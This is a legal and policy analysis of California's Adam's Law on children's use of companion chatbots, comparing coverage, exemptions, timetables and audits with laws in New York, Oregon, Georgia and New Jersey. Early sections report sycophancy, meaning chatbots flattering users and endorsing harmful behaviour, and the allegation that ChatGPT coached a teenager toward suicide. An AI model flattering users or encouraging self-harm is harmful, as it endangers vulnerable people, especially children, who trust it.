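# Could California's Adam's Law become the national standard for children's use of AI chatbots?

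## What is Adam's Law, and who says it could become a national standard?

Adam's Law (Senate Bill 1119, or SB 1119) is a California statute on children's use of companion chatbots. These are AI systems that converse in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026. The law requires a company that offers such a chatbot in California to find out which users are under 18. If the company lets them use the chatbot, it must also study how the product could harm them, give their parents controls, respond when a child seems close to suicide or self-harm, and, if it is large enough, submit to an outside audit.

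Four days after the signing, the business magazine Fortune ran a story on the law under a headline that ended "It could become a national standard". Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, quoted a LinkedIn post by Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, saying the company expected the law to "set the standard for AI youth safety moving forward". Forlini also reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations and were "equally involved". The idea deserves to be taken seriously because several of the companies that a national rule would cover have already had input on this law. This is still thin evidence about what the other forty-nine states will do, since O'Leary was predicting the success of a bill she had helped to shape, and taking part in California's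 negotiations doesn't commit any company to accepting the same rules elsewhere.

### The people making the claim

Others had suggested this before Fortune. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* carried the same idea on 1 September, the day after the legislature passed the bill, and the bill's three authors were already making the claim. In *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office on the bill's passage, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan called the bill "a new national standard", Padilla said it stood to become "the national blueprint", and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks believed it would become "a model for the country".

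Legislators often talk this way about their own bills, but these three also have a stake in this one because it builds on their earlier work. Padilla wrote California's first companion chatbot law, which Adam's Law extends. Bauer-Kahan wrote a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, and Adam's Law revives parts of it. Wicks wrote the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), under which a device's operating system or app store sends each app an age signal giving the user's age bracket. Adam's Law relies on that signal, so a state that copied it would have some reason to adopt AB 1043 too. The parents of Adam Raine, the teenager the law is named after, made a more modest claim in the same release, calling it a step forward for safety "in the state of California".

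OpenAI's interest needs more explanation because a year earlier the company was arguing against state AI laws in general. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, wrote that "in the absence of federal action" California could set a strong standard. She tied the bill to ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI had launched on 18 August, thirteen days before the bill passed. OpenAI's (2026) letter of support to Newsom listed the bill's main requirements and described the teen product as putting them into practice. A company that already offers such a product gives up relatively little under the law and gains if its rivals have to catch up.

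The letter also shows that OpenAI wanted to keep memory, the chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones, which the company calls "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers. According to *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in late June, a child's chatbot would have started in an "ephemeral mode" that deleted conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. The enacted text has no such mode. Memory is still off by default, but operators may allow it for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have controls that stop it from weakening the other safeguards. It is not clear who obtained that change.

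The letter is dated 28 August, the same day as the last amendments. Politico, as relayed by Gizmodo, reported that those amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Politico also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to reach Newsom that week, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly. This doesn't make O'Leary's prediction wrong, but it does mean that the standard she has in mind is a text her company can already accept.

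### Adam Raine's death and the laws of 2025

The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes companion chatbots as products marketed to provide emotional support, simulate friendship or romance, and fulfill social needs. California's legal definition is wider because it depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it. It may therefore cover ChatGPT, which most people would call a general assistant.

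Much of the worry about such systems concerns sycophancy, their tendency to flatter and agree. Developers tune chatbots with human feedback, which has the side effect of teaching them to confirm what users already think. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, cited a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often, on average, than people did. Users also came to trust the flattering systems more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery. The committee also noted that 42 state attorneys general had written to major developers to complain of sycophantic and delusional outputs. That letter is decent evidence that officials well beyond California want rules, though not that they want these rules in particular.

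Adam Raine was a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT coached him in planning and taking his own life, Newsday reported that October. The authors' press release presents the coaching as fact, but it is an allegation. Other families have made similar claims. KQED's courtroom report of 1 December 2026, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, described them as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

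California's first response was SB 243, Padilla's bill, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) has two layers. One protects every user:

- Operators, the companies that make companion chatbots available in the state, must tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.
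- They must keep and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content.
- They must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

The other layer protects only a user "the operator knows is a minor". For such a user, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, send a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. This is a knowledge trigger, meaning that the operator has no duties toward children until it knows, or ought to know, that a particular user is under 18. SB 243 doesn't require operators to find out users' ages, so an operator that never asked could owe a 13-year-old no more than it owed an adult.

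Bauer-Kahan's bill of the same year, AB 1064, would instead have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions, according to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The original bill was broader, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). It would also have banned social scoring and some facial recognition for children, and required developers to get a parent's written consent before training models on a child's personal information.

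Newsom vetoed AB 1064 hours after signing SB 243. Briefly's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* quotes his reason, which was that restrictions so broad "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of the products. This concern has some merit because nobody can fully predict what a chatbot will produce. A company would have struggled to show that its chatbot was not foreseeably capable of the forbidden conduct, so the safe course would have been to bar children from using it. Adam's Law keeps much of AB 1064's approach but requires only "reasonable measures to prevent" such conduct, which a company can take without guaranteeing the result.

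Two days after the veto, a statement in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025) blamed the technology industry's lobbying for the bill's defeat. Less than a year later, Bauer-Kahan and OpenAI were both praising Adam's Law. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, announced that it and OpenAI had merged their competing ballot initiatives into one measure. Other advocates objected to the measure's content and to the attempt to bypass the legislature, and the two organizations dropped it. SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill then built on its framework, so Adam's Law descends partly from a proposal that OpenAI had backed before any legislator took it up.

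In July, a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would burden startups disproportionately. Little opposition remained in the legislature by the end. The Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, whereas AB 1064 had first cleared the Assembly by 59 to 12. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists eight Democratic sponsors and one Republican. Newsom signed 13 child-safety bills that day, including this one, and Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, noted that it had broader support than the accompanying social media bill.

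### What the law contains

Summaries of SB 1119 in circulation often describe earlier drafts. The July version had annual audits under regulations from the Attorney General, and a twelve-hour deadline for alerting parents to danger, and neither survived. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, under which an operator that admits children must:

- determine each user's age, or else give every user the protections meant for children;
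- complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take measures against the risks it identifies;
- publish a child safety policy;
- keep a crisis protocol and, if a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line;
- start with settings that only a parent can change, including limits of one hour per session and two hours per day;
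- take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot conduct, from encouraging self-harm to simulating romantic interest in the child;
- refrain from selling children's personal information, and keep to restrictions on advertising;
- commission a child safety audit from an independent outside auditor every two years, with an exemption until 2032 for operators whose yearly revenue is below $500 million;
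- give outsiders a way to report incidents.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Harmed children, or parents on their behalf, can also sue, but only over some of the law's duties.

An operator that keeps children out avoids most of the listed requirements, but it must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Forlini therefore slightly overstates the case in reporting that Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated its way out of the bill.

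### The timetable, and a gap of six months

According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 and most of its obligations begin on 1 July 2027. The remaining dates are spread over several years.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect, and operators must determine users' ages |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, safety policies, crisis protocols, parental controls, conduct limits, and data and advertising rules begin |
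| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the Attorney General to open a complaints channel, and for operators to test whether children and parents can find the safety features |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of chatbots already on the market |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for operators with revenue below $500 million ends |

On a plain reading, Adam's Law removes SB 243's duties toward known minors six months before the replacement duties start. Its opening section rewrites the part of SB 243 that contained those duties and leaves them out. That section has no delay clause, so the change takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. The sections with the replacement duties each have a clause delaying them until 1 July 2027.

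During those months, neither chatbot statute will require operators to remind a child every three hours to take a break, tell every known child that the chatbot is an AI, or take measures against sexually explicit images. Families will not be able to sue under either statute for these failures, because SB 243's right to sue covers only duties still in its chapter, and the corresponding right in Adam's Law covers duties that have not yet begun. SB 243's general requirements will stay in force, including the suicide protocol and the AI notice for anyone who would otherwise be misled, as will other law. Oddly, operators must find out from January which users are children but need to do little with that information until July. It is also unclear what an operator must do if it chooses to treat every user as a child, since the protections it would have to extend to everyone will not yet be in effect.

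The deletion was clearly meant to remove overlap between the bill and SB 243, which TechNet, a technology trade association, had complained about in July. The missing date looks more like an oversight than a negotiated concession, though the text is not conclusive. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) records that another Padilla bill, which would have amended the same part of SB 243, went to the inactive file on 30 August, so it could not close the gap. The legislature could still pass a quick fix, but Newsom leaves office on 7 January 2027, so his successor would probably have to sign it.

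The six-month gap matters more for some operators than for others. OpenAI places users it identifies as teenagers in its teen product whether or not the law requires it, and has little reason to stop during the gap. A small companion app that did only the minimum under SB 243 could lawfully do less in those months. A state with no chatbot law could copy Adam's Law without this problem, but a state that already has a law like SB 243 would need to set the dates more carefully than California did.

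### What would count as a national standard

The people who predict a national role for the law do not all seem to mean the same thing. Padilla's "blueprint" and Wicks's "model" suggest that other lawmakers would copy the text. O'Leary's "standard" could just as easily refer to what companies do with their products. The Fortune headline fits either reading, and could also describe a federal statute. Any of these could happen without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

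Evidence that other states are copying California would be new bills that contain Adam's Law's distinctive provisions, preferably in its words, and that go on to pass. General resemblance is not enough. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September, nine days before Newsom signed Adam's Law. Those twelve states' laws already shared several themes, including AI disclosures, safeguards for minors and crisis protocols. Eleven of the states had acted before there was a final Adam's Law to copy, though some may have borrowed from SB 243. A duty to check ages would also be weak evidence, since Colorado's 2026 law has one, as Eichen and Leong note. A combination of provisions would be more convincing, such as age checks without a knowledge trigger together with risk assessments before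 release and independent audits.

If states adopted someone else's text, such as one backed by industry, that would be evidence against their copying Adam's Law. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get safety rules written to exempt some of their key products.

Companies could also spread the law by applying it everywhere, if they decide that one product is easier to run than fifty. The evidence would be a change in what children get in a state that does not require it, made after Adam's Law and because of it. ChatGPT for Teens does not qualify, because OpenAI launched it before the bill passed, and if anything the product influenced the bill. A much better example would be a companion app that previously had no time limit and began limiting a 14-year-old in Texas to two hours a day in July 2027. An operator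 that responded by barring children across the country would be a harder case, because the law would have changed its behavior nationally, but only the age check would have spread to other states.

Congress could adopt California's rules itself. The evidence for this would be a federal bill that includes the law's main duties, and its progress toward passage. Much would depend on whether the bill preempted, or displaced, state law. A federal statute could set California's rules as a minimum and let states go further. It could also adopt those rules and displace the state versions, which would make the substance of Adam's Law a national standard, though the California law itself would no longer apply. If a federal law on children and chatbots displaced state law but imposed weaker duties, California's children would have less protection than under the law Newsom signed in September.

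## Which chatbots and companies do the five states' laws cover?

Four of the five states, all but New Jersey, have enacted laws on companion chatbots. New Jersey's governor signed a children's online safety law in August 2026 that is easy to mistake for one. The other four states define a covered chatbot quite differently. All of their laws cover a typical romance app. California's and New York's almost certainly also cover ChatGPT, which Adam Raine's parents blame for his death, but Oregon's and Georgia's may not.

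### What each state enacted

Oregon was the first of the five to enact a law in 2026. Governor Tina Kotek signed Senate Bill 1546 (SB 1546) on 31 March, and BillSponsor's tracking page, *Oregon Senate Bill 1546*, lists the law's effective date as 1 January 2027. Georgia Governor Brian Kemp signed SB 540 on 11 May, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The roll calls in PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 540* total 264 votes for the bill and one against. Legislators in Republican-led Georgia seem to have agreed on chatbot rules for children at least as easily as California's did.

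New York has two laws. The legislature passed the older one as part of a 2025 budget bill, and it has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the newer one (S9051B in the Senate, A10379C in the Assembly) on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaving companies "a short turnaround", as LaCasse writes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The new law expressly leaves the old one in place, so a companion app in New York will have to comply with both.

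New York's bill doesn't seem to be an imitation of Adam's Law, though Hochul signed it seven weeks after Newsom signed California's. Senators had introduced it in January, and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) takes a different approach, banning a list of chatbot features for children. It also doesn't use California's definition of a companion chatbot.

### New Jersey's Kids Code

Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the New Jersey Kids Code Act (A4015/S3413) on 11 August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 September 2027. It is an age-appropriate design code, a type of law that requires online services to build children's privacy and safety into their products. The Governor's Office's announcement, *New Laws Establish an Age-Appropriate Design Code and Social Media Research Center*, is entirely about social media and does not mention chatbots.

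The Future of Privacy Forum's *A New Design Code Takes Root in the Garden State* ranks New Jersey's law among the broadest of its kind, and its thresholds are low. The law can cover a provider that has yearly revenue above $25 million or handles the personal data of 25,000 consumers or households. The provider must also offer a service that children are reasonably likely to use, a test it can meet if children make up just 2% of the audience. Most popular chatbots would probably meet these conditions.

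They would fail another one. As Mayer Brown's *New Jersey Enacts Children's Online Safety Package, Including New Design Code Requirements* (2026) explains, an "online service" under the Kids Code must:

- be open to the public;
- display content that account holders generate;
- have at least one account holder in New Jersey;
- make interaction with content associated with other individual account holders a central feature.

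A chatbot that talks with one person at a time does not meet the last condition, so the Kids Code does not cover ChatGPT or an ordinary romance app.

Coverage is less clear for some products. On certain companion apps, users create characters and publish them for others to chat with. Such a character is arguably content associated with another account holder, and chatting with it is the point of the app. A social network that includes a chatbot would itself come under the law, and the rules on default settings, notifications and manipulative design could then apply to the chatbot as well.

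Even so, a child using one of these products in New Jersey would get much less protection than Adam's Law provides. The Kids Code has no rules on what a chatbot may say to a child in crisis, and Mayer Brown notes that it doesn't require providers to keep children away from any content. The legislature had not settled on a chatbot law by mid-November, when Giella (2026) reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that two bills were still in committee.

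### How the states define a covered chatbot

Adam's Law takes its definition of a companion chatbot from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which defines it as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition mentions two ways of meeting those needs: showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The company's intent does not matter. Eichen and Leong interpret the definition to mean that a system qualifies if it can recall a user's past interactions and can meet social needs when the user prompts it to.

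Under Adam's Law, memory is off by default for children. An operator might argue that a chatbot without memory cannot sustain a relationship, so the version it gives to children is not a companion chatbot. The argument looks weak because a parent can turn memory back on, and the definition depends on what the system is able to do. It would be stronger for a product that had no memory for anyone.

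New York's 2025 law starts from design. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things:

- remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, in order to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged;
- asking questions about emotions that the user did not prompt;
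- keeping up an ongoing dialogue about personal matters.

The word "and" joins the three items, so a system that does only two of them is not an AI companion.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* repeats New York's definition almost word for word, and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has the same three items in slightly different words. But both states' exemptions for video game characters and smart speakers closely follow California's SB 243. The drafters seem to have combined New York's definition with California's exceptions, although they could also have taken both from a model bill. Either way, it's a poor sign for California as a template, because Oregon and Georgia chose a narrower definition than SB 243's, which was already law when they passed their bills.

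New York's 2026 law is much wider than any of these. It applies to a "covered AI companion", meaning a generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The system doesn't have to seem human, meet social needs or sustain a relationship. The definition covers practically every chatbot that consumers use, although Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes the law as restricting companion chatbots, as the law's title suggests.

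New York's new law has broad coverage, but the burden is limited because it restricts only the features on its list. An operator whose chatbot has none of them would not break the law. Avoiding them all may be difficult for a general assistant, since the list includes flattery and outputs framed as personal opinions.

### The exemptions

All four states try to exempt ordinary business software from their laws, but the exemptions differ enough that a company's product could be exempt in one state and regulated in another.

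| Type of system | California | New York (2026 law) | Oregon | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Exempt if it has no other use | Exempt if it cannot respond on other topics | Exempt if that is its sole purpose | Exempt if it does not sustain a relationship, or if its design does not aim at emotional attachment |
| Productivity, research or technical help | Exempt if it has no other use; research must be internal | Exempt if it cannot respond on other topics | Exempt if that is its sole purpose; research must be internal | Exempt if that is the main purpose of its design and marketing |
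| Education | Colleges only | No exemption | Exempt if that is its sole purpose | Narrow curriculum tools only |
| Video game characters | Exempt if they keep to the game | No exemption | Exempt if they keep to the game | Exempt if they keep to the game |
| Smart speakers | Exempt if they do not sustain a relationship or tend to elicit emotional responses | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt if their design does not aim at a lasting relationship or emotional attachment |

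Oregon also exempts software used only for financial services or for patient care in a facility. Georgia extends its video game exemption to film and television characters and to systems at theme parks, as long as they stay on their subject and avoid topics such as mental health and self-harm.

Oregon's exemption for smart speakers is broader than California's and Georgia's. Those two states do not exempt a device that forms a lasting relationship with its user, but Oregon has no such condition. A company could sell a speaker with a persistent, affectionate personality and argue that Oregon's law does not apply to it. The maker of a talking toy might try the same argument.

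California's exemption for colleges is also narrow, covering only those that offer a chatbot exclusively for educational settings. A parallel exemption covers employers that offer one to their staff for work. Most of the people who benefit from these exemptions will be adults. Both exemptions apply only to Adam's Law, so a college whose chatbot meets the definition would still need SB 243's suicide protocol.

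### Four products under the definitions

ChatGPT is the most important test of these definitions because its alleged conduct led California to pass Adam's Law. California's definition almost certainly includes it. ChatGPT can use earlier conversations and respond in a human-like way, and a lonely teenager can treat it as a friend whatever OpenAI built it for. Eichen and Leong say only that the law is likely to capture "some general purpose chatbots", but it would be very odd for a court to exclude ChatGPT from a law named after Adam Raine. In its letter of support, OpenAI tied the bill to its teen version of ChatGPT, which also suggests that the law covers the product. The exemption for productivity tools would not help OpenAI, since people use ChatGPT for many other things.

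New York's 2026 law covers ChatGPT even more clearly. The state's 2025 law might not cover it, because that law exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT fits this description. That argument would fail under the 2026 law, which incorporates the 2025 definition of an AI companion without the 2025 exemptions and exempts such tools only if they cannot respond on other topics.

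In Oregon and Georgia, OpenAI would have a decent case that ChatGPT is not covered. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations and will talk about a user's private life for as long as the user likes, but it is less clear that it asks unprompted questions about emotions, because many of its questions follow from something the user has just typed. The state, or in Oregon a user who sued, would also have to show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate a relationship. Forlini reports that OpenAI told California lawmakers its data showed most teenagers using the technology for specific projects. This would matter little under a test of what a system can do, but it would be useful evidence of what OpenAI designed ChatGPT to do.

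A state official or a harmed family could answer that memory, a warm tone and a humanlike voice are design choices that together simulate a relationship. A court might accept this, but the wording favors OpenAI, and neither state's legislature used the broader language available. The Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026) suggests wider coverage, describing protections for children on "conversational artificial intelligence platforms" in general. SB 540 defines "chatbot" broadly but places its duties on operators of an "AI companion chatbot", the narrower term.

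A romance app is an easier case because it remembers its users, asks how they feel and keeps up a personal conversation, so it meets every definition in the four states. But it could avoid Oregon's and Georgia's definitions by dropping one of the three required features. An app that flirted with a 15-year-old every night and remembered everything the child had told it would arguably fall outside both laws if it never raised the subject of feelings first. Courts may resist that result, but it follows from the text. California's law would still cover the app, because it would still be capable of meeting social needs.

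A shop's help bot is exempt in California, Oregon and Georgia as long as it handles only customer service. Oregon specifies that the exemption applies regardless of the software's ability to use natural language. New York is stricter and exempts the bot only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside" its purpose. Many help bots run on general-purpose models, and a determined customer can get some of them to write a poem or discuss a breakup. New York would cover such a bot as an AI companion unless the shop restricted it more tightly or made sure it had none of the features on the state's list.

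The states split more evenly on chatbots that tutor schoolchildren. Oregon exempts a tutor whose sole purpose is education, and Georgia exempts one designed only to support specific curriculum goals and not to provide open-ended companionship. California's education exemption covers only colleges, so a tutor for 12-year-olds escapes the law only if it falls outside the definition of a covered chatbot. A program that sets and marks algebra exercises would fall outside it, but one that remembers a pupil from week to week, encourages her when she is discouraged and chats about her day might well be covered.

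New York's 2026 law has no education exemption and seems to clearly cover tutoring chatbots built on generative AI. This could cause problems, because one of the features it bans is implying that the chatbot has an authority figure's role with the user, which a tutor can hardly avoid. The attorney general can make rules under the law and may use them to address this. Until then, schools' legal position will be much clearer in Oregon than in New York.

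### Which companies count as operators

In California, the operator is the person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. If a small company builds a romance app on a model rented from OpenAI, the small company is the operator. OpenAI's position is less certain, since Adam's Law does not address developers whose models other companies use. Georgia's SB 540 does address them. It creates no liability for the developer of a conversational AI service that a separate operator offers to the public, or for an app store, search engine or hosting provider that only gives access to a chatbot.

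Oregon's law covers anyone who controls an AI companion or makes one available. New York's extends to affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners that provide the chatbot. New York's 2026 law applies only to users who are physically in the state, so it does not protect a child from Brooklyn who opens an app while visiting New Jersey.

None of the four states exempts small companies as such. California delays only the audits for smaller operators, so its other duties apply to a two-person startup as they do to Google. The startup might fall outside New Jersey's Kids Code because of its size alone.

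### Operators that keep children out

Under Adam's Law, operators that do not admit children must only check users' ages and publish a description of the check. This is because, in GovBuddy's copy of the text, the definition of "operator" for most of the law includes only someone "who allows child users once age has been determined". The age check applies from 1 January 2027 and the duty to publish from 1 July 2027. Public prosecutors can sue operators that fail to meet either duty.

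Such an operator must still meet SB 243's duties toward all users. From July 2027, these will include reporting each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it referred users to crisis services.

Forlini's report that Anthropic "was able to negotiate out of having to abide by the bill" is therefore partly true. The provision exempts Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude is for adults only, from the risk assessments, parental controls and audits, but a sentence in its terms of service won't satisfy the age check requirement. The provision doesn't name Anthropic, and any operator can use it. The claim that Anthropic obtained it in the negotiations appears to come from OpenAI, a competitor, since it follows an account of the talks that Forlini attributes to an OpenAI spokesperson. If the claim is accurate, it suggests that Anthropic expected California's definition to include Claude,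 a general assistant not marketed as a companion.

It is unclear which rules apply when a child gets past the age check. If an operator makes a proper determination but mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, it has probably not "allowed" a child user, and the lighter rules still apply. If its check is so poor that children routinely get through, a prosecutor could argue that it does allow them and must meet all of the law's duties to children. The statute does not specify how many errors are too many. This matters to families because Adam's Law lets them sue only over duties that apply to operators that allow children. Parents whose child got past a careless check could not sue under Adam's Law for the failure of the check itself.

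This arrangement also gives companies a reason to exclude children altogether, the outcome Newsom feared when he vetoed AB 1064. Adam's Law makes it feasible to admit children, but companies that do so take on a long list of duties they could otherwise avoid. A small app with few young users may well decide to exclude them.

The other states have no equivalent provision. In Oregon and Georgia, most duties toward children apply only once an operator has reason to think that a particular user is a child. Until then, an operator that allows only adults can largely rely on its own rule, though it must still have a suicide protocol for every user. New York's 2026 law is closer to California's because it lets an operator offer the features it bans for children only to users the operator has determined, by an approved method, to be adults. Anthropic may therefore have more to do in California, where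 it supposedly negotiated an exemption, than in Oregon, where Claude may not count as an AI companion.

| State | Law | Signed | Takes effect | Systems covered | ChatGPT covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | 10 September 2026 | 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July 2027 | Systems capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Almost certainly |
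| New York | S9051B/A10379C | 28 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Nearly all generative AI that converses with users | Yes |
| New York | 2025 companion law | 2025, in the state budget | 5 November 2025 | Systems designed to simulate a relationship, with three required features | Doubtful |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | 31 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Systems designed to simulate a relationship, with the same three features | Doubtful |
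| Georgia | SB 540 | 11 May 2026 | 1 July 2027 | Systems designed to simulate a relationship, with the same three features | Doubtful |
| New Jersey | No companion chatbot law; Kids Code Act (A4015/S3413) | 11 August 2026 | 1 September 2027 | Online services centered on other account holders' content | No |

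## What do California's audits require, and does any other state require them?

Adam's Law relies on operators' own risk assessments and, for the larger companies, outside audits. New York, Oregon and Georgia do not require audits in their chatbot laws, and New Jersey's Kids Code does not cover ordinary chatbots. An audit requirement in another state's bill would therefore be a fairly clear sign of copying from California. But California's audit is weaker than most descriptions suggest, partly because detailed rules on auditors' independence do not become compulsory until most of the first audits are due.

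### The risk assessment

From 1 July 2027, an operator must complete a risk assessment before it makes a new or substantially modified chatbot available in California. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, an update is a substantial modification if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. The operator must evaluate four kinds of harm that a child could suffer from using the chatbot:

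- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The assessment must summarize the results for each harm and explain the operator's methods, including the public benchmarks, research and outside experts it consulted. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. This rule is useful because a developer can train a model to do well on a public test without making it much safer in a long conversation with an unhappy teenager. The operator must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it found.

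The law does not require the operator to publish the assessment or send it to the state. Parents will see only the child safety policy, which can be limited to a "high-level description" of how the chatbot prevents harm.

The enacted law ties risk assessments to releases, although earlier drafts required one every year. A company that releases four major versions of its chatbot in a year may need four assessments, while a small app that never changes materially may need none, even if it was on the market before July 2027. Some summaries wrongly describe the assessments as annual, including GovBuddy's and TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026), which attributes the phrase "annual risk assessments" to the governor's office.

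According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the late-June draft also told operators to consider differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities and data from actual use. The enacted text mentions none of these. An operator could apparently assess the risk to "child users" as a single group, although a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old face different dangers.

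### The audit

An operator must commission a child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot first becomes public after that date. A chatbot launched in early 2027 can therefore run for nearly two years without an audit. One audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and an audit under another law counts if its scope is substantially similar.

The operator must commission further audits every two years, and also before releasing a substantial modification if its risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Since the operator writes that assessment, it can avoid an early audit by concluding that its new model is no riskier than the old one. The auditor at the next regular audit might disagree, but by then children could have been using the model for almost two years.

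The auditor's task is to report whether the operator has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. The report must describe:

- the operator's policies for meeting each requirement;
- its measures against the risks to children, with documentation of how it tested them;
- its controls over crisis protocols, default settings, chatbot conduct, advertising and data;
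- any material departures from the law, with an explanation;
- the quality of its internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge of them.

The audit is largely a review of documents. The auditor has a right to all the documentation reasonably necessary for the job, but the statute doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to test the chatbot. A good auditor would probably want to test it by opening an account as a 14-year-old. Nothing in the law forbids that, but an operator that refused could point out that the law mentions only documents. The operator may also ban copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises.

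The operator must send a summary of the report to the Attorney General within 30 business days of receiving it. The summary must describe the auditor's findings on all five subjects, and a responsible company officer must attest that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The operator must also post a high-level summary on its website within 90 days of receiving the report.

The Attorney General can get the full report only "for cause", a term the law does not define. A death or a series of credible complaints would probably be enough. The operator then has 30 business days to hand over the report. It can redact trade secrets and private information if it explains why. The report stays confidential, but the Attorney General can use it to enforce the law.

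That confidentiality clause covers "a child safety audit report submitted to the Attorney General" but does not mention the summary that every audited operator must file. A journalist or researcher could therefore request the summaries under California's public records law. Other exemptions might block the request, but if it succeeded, the public would learn much more than it is likely to find on the companies' websites.

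Public prosecutors can seek penalties from an operator that skips its audit, but families cannot sue over a missing or careless one.

### Two operators, one above the revenue line and one below

Until 1 January 2032, the audit section exempts operators whose gross revenue was below $500 million in the previous calendar year. Suppose one company has yearly revenue of $5 billion and another, which runs a romance app, has $40 million. Both let children use their chatbots, which were on the market before 2027, and both release a new version in September 2027.

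| Date | Operator with $5 billion | Operator with $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Risk assessment before the new version's release | The same |
| 2 October 2028 | Receives its first audit report | No audit |
| Mid-November 2028 | Summary due to the Attorney General | Nothing due |
| 31 December 2028 | Public summary due | Nothing due |
| June 2029, on releasing a version that its own assessment rates as riskier | New audit before release | Risk assessment only |
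| October 2030 | Next regular audit due, unless the 2029 audit restarted the two-year clock | Nothing due |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits continue | Exemption ends |

The statute doesn't set a new deadline for smaller companies in 2032. The general deadline for chatbots already on the market will have passed three years earlier, so a cautious company would finish its audit by 1 January 2032. A company that outgrows the exemption before then has the same problem. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2029, the audit section applies to it from 1 January 2030.

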